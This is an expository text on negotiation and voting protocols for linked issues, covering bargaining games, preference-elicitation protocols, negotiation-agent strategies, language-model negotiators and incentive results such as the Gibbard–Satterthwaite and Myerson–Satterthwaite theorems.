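If the first party starts, the equilibrium outcome is c when the rankings are known. If she plays as if her ranking were a, b, e, f, d, c, the outcome is b, which she prefers. A party can therefore gain by copying the strategy that is right for a different ranking.

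As an alternative, Erlich and colleagues suggest a *maxmin strategy*, which gives a party the best result she can guarantee against any opponent. She offers packages from the upper part of her ranking, accepts any offer from that part and refuses the rest. Ana can guarantee one of her top five packages (Y3, Y2, Y1, X2, X3), and Ben one of his (X1, Z1, Y1, X2, Z2). If both play this way, they get Y1 or X2.

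If Ana happens to open with X2, Ben accepts because it is among his top five, even though both prefer Y1. As a rule of thumb, Erlich and colleagues recommend always offering the best package still available. Under this rule, Ana offers Y3, Ben X1, Ana Y2, Ben Z1 and Ana Y1, which Ben accepts. Each offers the same packages, in the same order, as they would list in fallback bargaining.

A pair of maxmin strategies is an equilibrium in the weaker sense that each party prepares for the worst ranking the other could have. For Ana, the worst case is that Ben's ranking is exactly the reverse of hers. The middle package is then the only one in the top five of both lists, and no strategy could get her anything better. This standard is cautious because it ignores how unlikely such an opponent may be.

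If only Ana knows both rankings and Ben plays cautiously, she can offer whichever of his top five she likes best. In the venue example that is Y1, so she does no better than if they both knew both rankings. If only Ben knew both rankings, he could not do better than Y1 either.

### Offering a set of options

Echenique and Núñez reach their compromise rule through a different game, which they call the *multimatum*. The first party offers a set of policies. The second party either picks a policy from that set or replies with another set that is at least as large. If it replies with another set, the first party must pick a policy from it.

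Under the size rule, a party that makes a small, selfish first offer lets the other party reply with an equally small and selfish one. In the tariff negotiation, suppose the country, which wants a high tariff, moves first and offers every tariff from 90% to 100%. This set covers 10% of all possible tariffs, so the EU may reply with the range from 0% to 10%. The country can then get a tariff of at most 10%.

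Now suppose the country offers the range from 50% to 100%. If the EU picks from this range, it chooses a tariff of 50%. If it replies with a set of the same size, its best choice is the range from 0% to 50%, from which the country picks 50%, so the EU gains nothing by refusing. The country would get less by offering a smaller set, because the EU would reply with a set of its own, and less by offering a larger one, because the EU could pick a tariff below 50%. The outcome is therefore 50%, which is also Echenique and Núñez's compromise.

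They prove that the equilibrium outcomes of the game are exactly their compromises, provided that neither party already has its best nearby policy at a compromise. Whoever sets up the game only has to check the sizes of the sets and does not need to know the parties' preferences, though the parties still need to know each other's.

In *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise*, Barberà and Coelho (2024) analyze similar games for finite lists. In one, the first party chooses a number *k*. The second then decides who draws up a shortlist of *k* options and who picks the winner from it. The table shows the outcomes for Ana and Ben, again assuming they know each other's rankings.

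| Length of shortlist | Ana draws it up, Ben picks | Ben draws it up, Ana picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y3 | X1 |
| 2 to 4 | Y2 | X1 |
| 5 to 7 | Y1 | Y1 |
| 8 | X1 | Y2 |
| 9 | X1 | Y3 |

If Ana chooses a number from 5 to 7, the outcome is Y1 whichever role Ben takes. If she chooses any other number, Ben can take the role that gives him X1. Ana therefore chooses 5, 6 or 7, much as a child cuts a cake evenly when another child will choose the first piece. Barberà and Coelho show that the result of this game is always in the set selected by fallback bargaining.

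The games become harder to judge when the parties choose several people at once, because rankings of individual candidates don't determine which group each party prefers. In one of Barberà and Coelho's examples, two parties have to appoint four of six candidates. The first ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the second ranks them 1, 2, 6, 4, 5, 3. The shortlist game appoints candidates 1, 2, 4 and 5. This is efficient if both parties care most about avoiding bad appointees, but if they care most about getting good ones, both would prefer candidates 1, 2, 3 and 6.

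### One package or one issue at a time

So far Ana and Ben have made offers on complete packages. Suppose they instead use alternating offers and vetoes to choose the venue first and then the month. With three options, each can refuse one offer. Ana keeps out venue Z and Ben keeps out venue Y, which leaves X. Once the venue is X, Ana keeps out month 1 and Ben keeps out month 3, which leaves month 2. They end up with X2, although both prefer Y1.

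Thinking ahead doesn't help them. They would settle on month 2 at Y and month 1 at Z, so the choice of venue is a choice among Y2, X2 and Z1, and both rank X2 second. They also get X2 if they start with the month, because they will choose venue X whatever the month. Changing the order does not let them trade the venue for the month.

Fatima and colleagues compare three procedures for negotiating several issues, each of which is a pie that the two parties can divide however they like. In the *package deal*, each offer covers every issue, and the other party accepts or refuses all of it. In *simultaneous* negotiation, the parties settle the issues at the same time but independently. In *sequential* negotiation, they settle them one after another.

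In one example, Ana and Ben bargain over two pies, and the discount factor δ is 1/2. The first pie is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and the second is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Each pie has two rounds of bargaining available, and Ana makes the first offer on each. In sequential negotiation, the second pie has lost half its value by the time they discuss it.

| Procedure | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
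| Package deal | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Simultaneous | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sequential, first pie first | 1 | 1.25 |
| Sequential, second pie first | 1.25 | 1 |

If Ben refused the package, he could take both shrunken pies in the next round, worth a total of 1.5 to him. Ana has to match this, and she gives up the least by offering him three quarters of the first pie, which he values more than the second. She keeps the other quarter and all of the second pie. When they negotiate the pies separately, she has to give him half of each.

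Ana gets the whole benefit of the package deal here, but with three rounds both gain. Ana's total then rises from 2.25 under simultaneous negotiation to about 2.44 under the package deal, and Ben's rises from 0.75 to about 1.13. Fatima and colleagues prove that, in their model, neither party does better under the other two procedures than under the package deal, and that only the package deal is always Pareto optimal.

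Fatima and colleagues say the same about interdependent issues, but their model covers only a limited form of interdependence. A party's total utility is still a weighted sum of her shares, so whether she wants more of one pie never depends on how the parties divide the others. Ana's preferences over months, which change with the venue, do not fit the model. They acknowledge that more complex utilities would make the best trade much harder to calculate and would require approximation.

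The table also shows that the order of the issues matters, as it does in sequential voting, though for a different reason. Each party wants to start with the pie they value more, before it shrinks.

The parties may also choose the order of the issues as they bargain. In and Serrano studied bargaining in which each offer covers one issue, chosen by the proposer. When the parties lose little by waiting, they found many equilibria, some with delayed agreements. Flamini shows in *A Note on Agenda Restrictions in Multi-issue Bargaining* that there is only one equilibrium if some time has to pass between settling one issue and starting on the next.

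Acharya and Ortner (2012), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, find that two parties may delay agreement on a current issue until a later one can be negotiated, if one party cares more about the current issue and the other cares more about the later one. If they can settle part of an issue, they never leave the current one completely open, but they may keep some of it to trade later.

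When agreements take effect also matters. *The Game of Negotiations* points out that a single-pie model fits many issues only if each offer covers all of them, the other party must accept or refuse the whole offer, and nothing takes effect until everything is settled. If Ana and Ben sign a contract for venue X before they discuss the month, they can no longer move to Y1.

Real negotiators seem to benefit from discussing several issues at once. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had people bargain over multiple issues in a laboratory, where they had to find out which issues to trade and at what price. They often traded the efficient set of issues even without information about individual issues, but good agreements depended heavily on being able to bundle issues. More information made agreement more likely when there was little to gain from a deal, but it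 could backfire by encouraging people to take more risks.

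## Negotiating linked issues without revealing preferences

Most of the protocols so far work best when Ana and Ben know each other's rankings. If they don't and would rather keep their own private, each has to search for good packages using only their own preferences. They could check nine packages one at a time, but a hundred yes/no issues give about 10³⁰ packages, which is too many to check. Li and colleagues designed their protocol to handle both private preferences and large numbers of packages.

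### Growing a tree of partial packages

The protocol builds packages one issue at a time, in a random order. If the venue comes first, Ana and Ben start with three partial packages, X, Y and Z, which leave the month undecided. In each round, each secretly proposes one available option. Once both have proposed the same partial package, even in different rounds, it *opens*, and new options that also specify the next issue replace it. If X opens, for example, X1, X2 and X3 become available. Neither may propose the same option twice. Ana and Ben agree when both have proposed the same complete package.

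Each party judges a partial package by the best complete package it could still lead to. For Ana, Y is as good as Y3 and X is as good as X2, so she proposes Y before X. If her CP-net has no circular dependencies, she can find this best package the same way she finds her overall favorite, but with some values already fixed.

Each party sees only which options are available, not the other's proposals. But when X becomes available, Ana can infer that Ben has proposed it.

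Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with two parties and three yes/no issues. They write 1 for yes, 0 for no and a dash for an undecided issue. The first party's ranking begins 111, 101, 001. The second party's ranking is 100, 000, 001, 101, 111, 011, 010, 110.

| Round | First party proposes | Second party proposes | What opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–– | 1–– | 1–– |
| 2 | 11– | 10– | nothing |
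| 3 | 10– | 0–– | 10– |
| 4 | 101 | 100 | nothing |
| 5 | 0–– | 101 | 101 and 0–– |

In round 5, the second party proposes 101, which the first proposed in round 4, so they have an agreement. But 0–– opens in the same round, and it might contain a package the second party likes better. The rules therefore require the first party, who has just proposed 0––, to name her favorite package in it. She names 001. The second party prefers it to 101 and adds it to the list of agreements.

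In the second phase, the parties look for improvements. For each agreement, each party names the packages she could still hope for that she likes as much as the agreement, or that she cannot compare with it because her CP-net is incomplete. The other party may replace the agreement with one of these. In this example, neither party has a package to name, so 101 and 001 both remain, and the protocol picks one at random.

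Neither 101 nor 001 is Pareto-dominated, since the first party prefers 101 and the second prefers 001. Fallback bargaining would select 001 without a coin toss, because both parties rank it third, while one party ranks 101 second and the other ranks it fourth.

### How much searching it saves

Li and colleagues tested the protocol on random CP-nets. For yes/no issues, they ran 1,000 negotiations for each number of issues and reported these averages:

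| Issues | Possible packages | Packages each party considers | Comparisons each party makes | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 45 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2⁵⁰ | 78 | 207 | 84 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 155 | 411 | 168 | 30 |

The number of packages each party considers grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues, even though the number of possible packages doubles with each added issue. Another 500 runs for each number of issues used issues with up to five values each. With 25 of these issues, each party considered about 38 packages and made 267 comparisons, but the negotiation took 301 seconds because each comparison was harder.

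These CP-nets were fairly simple, since each issue depended on at most five others and there was never more than one chain of arrows from one issue to another. Because the preferences were random, the two parties also often wanted the same thing by chance, so the averages may be too optimistic for parties whose interests clash.

The experiments measured only effort. For the quality of the agreements, Li and colleagues rely on a proof that they are always Pareto-optimal.

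### An agreement that both would give up

The venue example contradicts that proof. The following calculation applies Li and colleagues' published rules to Ana's and Ben's full rankings, with the venue first, though the calculation itself is not in their paper.

| Round | Ana proposes | Ben proposes | What opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | nothing |
| 2 | X | Z | X |
| 3 | X2 | X1 | nothing |
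| 4 | X3 | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y3 | Y1 | nothing |
| 6 | Y2 | X2 | X2 |

After round 2, Ana can choose from X1, X2, X3 and Z. She proposes X2 and then X3. Ben proposes X1 and then Y, which could still give him Y1. His second proposal opens Y, so Ana goes back to her favorites and proposes Y3 and Y2. Ben proposes Y1 and then X2. Since Ana proposed X2 in round 3, they agree on it and the first phase ends.

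Ana and Ben both prefer Y1. Ben has already proposed it, and Ana would have proposed it in round 7. The second phase doesn't help, because it deals only with ties and gaps, and neither ranking has any.

The second phase would help if Ana had only her CP-net and not her full ranking. She would make the same six proposals but could not compare Y1 with X2, so she would name Y1 in the second phase, and Ben would accept it.

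Starting with the month leads to the same bad agreement. The proposals, with Ana's first in each pair, are then (3, 1), (2, 2), (Y2, X2), (1, Z2), (Y1, X1) and (X2, Z1). This time Ana has proposed Y1, and Ben would propose it in round 7.

The proof wrongly assumes that a party always proposes better options before worse ones. On that assumption, if both parties preferred Y1 to X2, both would have proposed Y1, or something leading to it, before X2. When the venue was negotiated first, Ana proposed Y before X2. But Ben had not proposed Y yet, so it stayed closed and she went on to propose X2. When Y opened, it gave her options she preferred to X2, but she could not withdraw X2.

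A different stopping rule closes the gap, at least for rankings without ties. The parties treat their first agreement as provisional, and each keeps making proposals as long as some available option could lead to a package she prefers to it. If both propose another complete package and say they prefer it, it replaces the provisional agreement. They stop when neither has such an option left.

To see why this works, suppose they stop at X2 although both prefer Y1. Y could lead to Y1, so each must have proposed Y before stopping, and Y must have opened. Each must then have proposed Y1 as well. Each new provisional agreement is better for both than the last, so both would have preferred Y1 to whatever provisional agreement they had at the time. Y1 would have replaced it, and they could not have stopped at X2. With more issues, the same argument applies at each level of the tree.

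In the venue example, the new rule adds one proposal. Ana proposes Y1 in round 7, and they agree on it. In larger negotiations, the rule could add many more rounds, and we can't tell how many from Li and colleagues' averages.

Ana could also have avoided X2 under the original rules. If she proposes Y1 in round 5 instead of Y3, her proposal matches Ben's in that round and they agree on Y1. The prescribed strategy is therefore not always a best response, even when the other party follows it. But Ana would have to guess Ben's proposal, which is hard when proposals are secret.

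### Groups

Li and colleagues say that their protocol needs only minor changes to work for more than two parties. But if an option opens only after everyone has proposed it, one person can keep it closed. A successor protocol from 2014 instead lets a majority open a partial package, also without requiring anyone to give a full list of preferences.

The group's choice is then always in the *Smith set*, the smallest set of packages in which every member beats every package outside the set in a pairwise majority vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the set's only member, so the protocol finds it.

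If there is none, the guarantee can be very weak. In the earlier example of three voters who all preferred 001 to 110, the Smith set contains all eight packages. Package 110 beats 010, which beats 011, which beats 001, which beats 110. Cycles like this one connect all the packages, so the guarantee does not exclude 110.

Diago, Ramchurn and colleagues, in *Distributed Negotiation for Collective Decision-making*, divide the negotiation by issue. They study households that want to buy energy together and have to agree on a provider, a product, a tariff, a contract length and a payment method. Each household says which issues it cares about but keeps its utilities private. Households that care about similar issues form groups to negotiate over them, and those that support the same proposal form an *alliance*. Alliances then merge or refine their proposals until a majority of all households supports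 a proposal that covers every issue.

An alliance accepts anything that its least demanding member would accept, so the other members may have to concede. If two alliances have no issues in common, they can combine their proposals. This saves time but, like voting on each issue separately, risks combining choices that don't fit together. For example, one alliance may have settled the provider and another the contract length without anyone checking whether the two are compatible. The final majority vote on the whole contract gives some protection.

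### Guessing utilities

Most negotiation software uses utilities to decide what to offer and accept, but users may find it easier to describe their preferences in a CP-net. *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2014) proposes several ways to estimate utilities from a CP-net.

The simplest is to count steps up from the worst package. Each step changes one issue to a value the user likes better, and a package's *depth* is the length of the longest chain that leads to it. Dividing by the greatest depth gives a utility between 0 and 1. For Ana's CP-net, the method gives:

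| Package | Depth | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|
| Y3 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Y2 | 6 | 0.86 |
| X2 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Y1, X3 | 4 | 0.57 |
| X1 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Z1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Z2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Z3 | 0 | 0.00 |

The estimates agree with everything in the CP-net, but they rank X2 above Y1, while Ana actually prefers Y1. Software that used these estimates would turn down Y1 in favor of X2. Another method scores a package by how many packages are certainly better and how deep those packages are. It gives X2 and Y1 equal utility because only Y3 and Y2 are certainly better than either. Aydoğan and colleagues also try random utilities that fit the CP-net and a version of PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages.

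The tests of these methods used holiday preferences collected from people both as CP-nets and as full numerical utilities, along with automatically generated preferences. A software agent negotiated using the guessed utilities, and its agreements were scored using the real ones. With most methods, the agent did almost as well as one that knew the real utilities, and it sometimes reached agreement sooner.

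The opponent in these tests had separable preferences, so the issues were linked for only one side. The methods also need a graph of all possible packages, which rules them out for a hundred issues.

A negotiator can also try to guess what the other side wants. Jonker and Robu, in *Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation with Efficient Use of Incomplete Preference Information*, study the sale of a car with accessories. Each party may reveal how important some issues are to it. The seller's software estimates how important the other issues are to the buyer by measuring how much her demands change between offers. If she keeps asking for a good CD player but soon settles for a basic tow hitch, the CD player is probably more important to her.

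The first three offers were usually enough for a useful estimate. Combined with the information the parties had revealed, these estimates led to agreements on or close to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. But Jonker and Robu tuned the estimates to this kind of sale. Their parties also value each issue separately and add up the values, so a buyer who wants extra speakers only with a good CD player would not fit the model.

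### Matching the other side's concessions

A party can use a strategy called MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) without guessing anything about the other side. She ranks all the packages from best to worst for herself and proposes them in that order. She makes a new proposal only if she has made no more distinct proposals than the other party, and otherwise repeats an old one. She accepts an offer if it is at least as good for her as the worst package she is currently willing to propose.

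If Ana starts, she and Ben make the same offers as under Erlich and colleagues' rule of thumb and agree on Y1. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, notes that any agreement MiCRO reaches is Pareto-optimal. By the time a party will accept a package, she has already proposed every package she likes better. Ana and Ben had no such guarantee in the tree because some of their better options became available late.

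MiCRO may fail to reach an agreement, though, when one side has much less room to concede. Suppose Ana would rather have no event than accept anything below Y2, while Ben would accept any package. Ana offers Y3 and Y2, and then can only repeat earlier offers. Ben offers X1, Z1 and Y1, and then stops making new offers because he has made more different ones than she has. They end up with no event, although both would prefer Y2.

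*An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, the 2022 paper that introduced MiCRO, reports that the strategy outperformed the strongest entrants from four years of an international competition for negotiation software. Many of those entrants tried to model their opponents. The paper concludes that the competition's test cases are too simple. Those cases use separable preferences, so MiCRO's success in them is not evidence about linked issues. The strategy can be used with linked issues because it needs only a ranking of the packages, but someone has to rank every package.

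With three or more parties, a negotiator has to decide whose concessions to match. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) proposes matching the party that has conceded least. If two parties matched the one that had conceded most, they would keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party waited for a package it liked.

The first version of the strategy could get stuck when one party accepted another's offer instead of making a new one, and a third party rejected it. Since nobody had made a new proposal, nobody had to concede further. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting an acceptance as a concession. The revised strategy outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, which involved three parties at a time.

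Mohammad argues that researchers should put more effort into designing protocols and less into designing strategies for the usual exchange of offers. He describes a protocol called TAU, in which the parties agree on a package only when each has both offered it and accepted it from the other. A party that repeats an offer must go on repeating it. In the strategy he recommends, a party first offers every package that is worse for her than no agreement, then offers the rest from best to worst. She accepts only packages at least as good for her as no agreement.

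This solves the problem that MiCRO had when Ana would accept only Y3 and Y2. She spends seven rounds offering packages she would refuse, while Ben works down his list. She then offers Y3 in round 8 and Y2 in round 9. Ben offered Y2 in round 6, so they agree on it if Ana speaks first in each round. If Ben speaks first, he offers Y3 in round 9 and they agree on Y3.

According to Mohammad, the recommended strategies are in equilibrium and always find a Pareto-optimal agreement if an acceptable one exists, as long as there are only two parties and certain ties don't occur. But the equilibrium must depend on what the parties believe about each other. If Ana knew that Ben would accept any package and follow the strategy to the end, she could repeat Y3 until he offered it too. This would be risky if he might prefer no event to Y3. Mohammad also acknowledges that the protocol reveals more about preferences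 than ordinary offers do, since a party may have to go through most of her list.

### Answering a mediator's questions

Parties can also hide their preferences from each other but answer a mediator's questions. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, Robu and Klein (2025) study how many questions the mediator needs to ask when there are many linked yes/no issues. They connect two issues in a graph if the value of one affects how much a party cares about the other. The mediator then looks for a few issues whose removal would split the graph into small clusters.

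Suppose one issue connects a cluster of four issues with a cluster of three, and each issue has two possible values. Checking every combination of the eight issues takes 2⁸ = 256 evaluations. But once the connecting issue's value is fixed, the mediator can find the best choice for each cluster separately. Trying both values takes 2 × (2⁴ + 2³) = 48 evaluations.

Robu and Klein tested the method on graphs with 50 issues and 50 links, which allow about 10¹⁵ packages.

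| Pattern of links | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| A few issues have most of the links | 60,669 |
| Mostly between neighboring issues | 142,336 |
| Random | 806,912 |

Graphs with a few central issues are easiest to split. For these graphs, the method remains practical with hundreds of issues, and Robu and Klein estimate that it would also save an enormous amount of work with 2,000. They expect such graphs to be common in practice, but they tested the method on artificial ones. If each issue had many more links, the method would save little work.

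In these tests, the mediator asked how much a package was worth to a party. Asking only which of two packages the party preferred took about four to five and a half times as many questions.

Li and colleagues' protocol took only about 400 comparisons from each party for 100 issues, but it may settle for a much worse package. Robu and Klein's mediator finds the package with the highest total utility, which cannot be Pareto-dominated. Their model includes a payment between the parties, so utilities can be added up in money. The parties keep their preferences hidden from each other, but the mediator has to know which issues interact and learns a great deal about those preferences from tens of thousands of answers.

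### Language models that negotiate

In recent studies, large language models negotiate in ordinary language. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which several parties have to settle five issues with four options each, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 possible packages. Each party receives private scores for the options and a private threshold. One party might get 44 points for its favorite option on the fourth issue and at most 10 on each of three others. In each round, one party proposes a complete package. An option's score does not depend on what is chosen on other issues, so the task is difficult because good trades are hard to find, not because the issues are linked.

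In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of language-model agents negotiated over several issues. They exchanged packages and concessions much as competent people would, and reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average. But only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-optimal, and the average agreement lost 20.5% of the joint value available.

Both sides wanted the same thing on one of the issues and only had to notice this to gain from it, but they missed it in 76.6% of the agreements. Dishonesty was not the main problem, since the loss was 19.5% even when agents disclosed their preferences honestly. It was 21.6% when they disclosed them strategically, a difference that could be due to chance.

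*From Chats to Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern in 160 buying and selling tasks. Claude, Anthropic's model, came close to the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. But Claude's agreements often gave one side much more than the other, and only about 8% of either model's agreements were both efficient and reasonably fair.

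## Private information and the incentive to misreport

The contrast between voting with complete information and negotiation without it is too simple, because "incomplete information" can mean three different things:

- Whoever works out the result lacks some of the participants' preferences.
- The participants do not know each other's preferences.
- A participant's own ranking has gaps.

Voting has all three problems. In the town with the pool and the tennis court, officials who counted yes and no votes could not tell that 100 of the 101 voters wanted exactly one project. Voters in a large referendum don't know how most of the others rank the packages. A voter who fills in a CP-net like Ana's may not have decided whether she prefers Y1 to X2. Brandt and colleagues' handbook has a chapter on voting with incomplete information.

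When people have a reason to lie about their preferences, it does not help much to collect more preferences with a longer ballot or to have voters think harder about packages they have not yet compared.

### Lying on a ballot

Under the Borda count, Y1 beat X1 by 12 points to 11, although Ben prefers X1. If he reverses the order of the third, fourth and fifth options on his list, so that it begins X1, Z1, Z2, X2, Y1, then Y1 drops to 10 points and X1 wins with 11.

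The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that under any voting rule except a dictatorship, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. It applies when the rule always picks a single winner, at least three outcomes can win, and voters may have any ranking. Two yes/no issues give four possible packages, so the theorem applies to almost any vote on linked issues.

The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by lying in at least one preference profile, and that voter may need to know a lot about the others' preferences to recognize such a profile. If Ana had ranked Z2 first, Y1 second, and X1 and Z1 last, Ben's lie would have turned a win for Y1 into a win for Z2, which he likes less. Honesty can therefore be safer for a voter who doesn't know the others' preferences.

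The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking, so it does not apply when their preferences are restricted to separable ones. If such voters decide each yes/no issue by a separate majority vote, none of them can gain by lying, although they may all prefer another package to the winning one.

The problem returns when an issue has three or more values, since the theorem then applies to that issue by itself. One remedy works when the values have a natural order and each voter likes a value less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Brandt and colleagues' handbook illustrates it with five hikers choosing the length of a hike. If they take the average of their stated ideals, know each other's true ideals and all vote strategically, four will say zero and the fifth, Ali, will say five times her true ideal. If they take the median instead, nobody gains by exaggerating. Ana's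 and Ben's rankings of the months meet this condition at every venue, but Ana can't name her ideal month until she knows the venue.

Not every restriction on preferences helps. In *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025), voters divide a budget among projects and judge a result only by its distance from their ideal division. The paper shows that if there are three or more projects, and voters may ask for fractional amounts but the result must use whole units, dictatorship is again the only truthful rule under which every division can win.

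### Voting when the other results are uncertain

A voter whose preferences are not separable has to guess how the other issues will turn out. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2012) studies this problem for simultaneous majority votes on yes/no issues. In the model, each voter knows what every package is worth to her, but she knows only how likely each set of values is for the other voters.

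They compare a voter who wants two measures to pass together to a bidder who wants two items together when the seller auctions them separately. The bidder may win only one item and have to pay for something he doesn't want on its own. The voter runs a similar risk if she votes for both measures.

In the working-paper version, Ahn and Oliveros (2010) show how severe the problem can be with an example that has three types of voter. With specific numbers filled in, it looks like this:

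| Chance that a voter has this type | Value of both measures | Only measure 1 | Only measure 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the 98% all plan to vote yes on both measures, each of them would do better to vote no on measure 1. Consider one of them in an electorate of 1,001. Her vote on measure 1 matters only if the other 1,000 voters split 500 to 500. Only voters who want neither measure vote against measure 1, so a tie means that there are 500 of them, and they all vote against measure 2 as well. Among the 500 who support measure 1, at least one almost certainly wants only that measure, so measure 2 fails. If her vote decides measure 1, she is therefore choosing between measure 1 alone, worth 0 to her, and neither measure, worth 0.1.

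Every voter of her type can reason the same way, so voting yes twice is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without dominated strategies, the 98% vote no on both measures. Both fail in a large election, although nearly everyone wanted both to pass. If these voters valued "neither" at 0 instead of 0.1, they would have no reason to vote no, and both measures would pass.

The argument is correct but requires very sophisticated voters. With these numbers, the chance of such a tie is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰, and a voter who simply expects measure 2 to pass would vote yes on measure 1. Ahn and Oliveros acknowledge that less sophisticated voters might behave differently. The example is better as evidence that equilibrium can be inefficient than as a forecast of how a real electorate would vote.

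Their general results also concern equilibrium. If every set of values is possible, it is never an equilibrium for everyone to vote for her favorite package. With two issues, the result can also remain uncertain however large the electorate is, even if everyone knows the proportions of the different types. This happens when about a quarter of the voters have each of these rankings:

- both, only 1, neither, only 2
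- only 1, neither, only 2, both
- neither, only 2, both, only 1
- only 2, both, only 1, neither

To see roughly why, suppose everyone expects both measures to pass. Three quarters of the voters prefer "only 2" to "both", so they would vote against measure 1. If everyone expects "only 2", three quarters prefer "neither" and would vote against measure 2. In the same way, expecting "neither" leads to "only 1", and expecting "only 1" leads back to "both". No confident prediction can come true, so the equilibrium has to leave both results in doubt. With separable preferences, a large election is unpredictable only if voters are exactly as likely to want a measure as not.

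In the example with the 98%, "both" was the Condorcet winner but lost. Ahn and Oliveros find conditions under which a Condorcet winner is sure to win a large election on two issues. One is that what the majority wants on one measure does not depend on the other, and voters either all see the measures as complements or all see them as substitutes. Plurality voting on packages always has an equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner, but it can also have worse ones.

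Payments could in principle remove the incentive to misreport. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person reports how much every package is worth to her and pays for any loss that her report causes the others. Reporting honestly is then always a best response, and if everyone does so, the group gets the package with the highest total value. Ahn and Oliveros consider the payments and the communication required impractical in many situations. Payments are normal in bargaining, but they raise another difficulty there.

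### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with one object and one possible buyer. They make these assumptions:

- Each side knows only its own value for the object, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and a dollar is worth the same to them with or without the object.
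- Either side can walk away after learning its own value.
- Nobody outside the negotiation contributes money.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem states that no protocol has an equilibrium in which trade occurs exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Suppose the seller's cost of giving up the object and the buyer's value for it are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The table compares efficient trade with the best that any protocol can achieve in equilibrium and with a fixed price of 1/2 that either side may refuse.

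| | Efficient trade | Best equilibrium | Fixed price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trade if | the value exceeds the cost | the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4 | the cost is below 1/2 and the value is above it |
| Probability of trade | 1/2 | 9/32 | 1/4 |
| Expected gain | 1/6 | 9/64 | 1/8 |

Private information prevents seven sixteenths of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so the expected gain falls by only about 16%. Even the fixed price, which gives neither side a reason to lie, secures three quarters of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

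A simple protocol studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson reaches the best equilibrium. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.5 and the value is 0.7, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55. They don't trade, and they miss a gain of 0.2, because each tried to get a better price.

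Some of the assumptions matter a great deal. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption about money and finds that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the parties' utilities too strongly. A later version shows that enough risk aversion can also make efficient trade possible.

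### The right to walk away

A payment rule that makes honesty safe shows where the theorem comes from. The buyer reports a value *v* to a broker, and the seller reports a cost *c*. If *v* exceeds *c*, they trade, the buyer pays *c*, and the seller receives *v*. Neither can improve the price by lying, because each side's price depends only on the other's report.

Each side gains *v* − *c*, so together they gain twice what the trade is worth. The broker has to supply the difference, which averages 1/6 in the uniform case. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other way of ensuring efficient trade needs a smaller subsidy.

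The broker could recover the money by charging each side a fee of 1/12. Both would agree to this before learning their values, since each expects to gain 1/6 from the scheme. But a seller who already knows her cost expects to gain only (1 − *c*)²/2, which is less than the fee if her cost is above about 0.59. A buyer who knows his value is below about 0.41 also expects to gain less than the fee. If these traders can walk away after learning their values, they will, and the broker can no longer cover the subsidy.

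If the traders lack that right, a scheme can combine honest reports, efficient trade and balanced payments. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already shown this for a wide range of decisions, provided that participants have to stay even if they expect to lose. A public authority can sometimes impose such a scheme on its members, as an election imposes its result on voters, but two independent traders have no reason to accept it.

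The right to walk away can be less damaging when the parties negotiate over several things. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) extend the problem to two different assets in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. The assets are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less.

| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
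|---|---|---|
| Complements | Efficient trade is never possible | Sometimes possible |
| Substitutes | Sometimes possible | Never possible |

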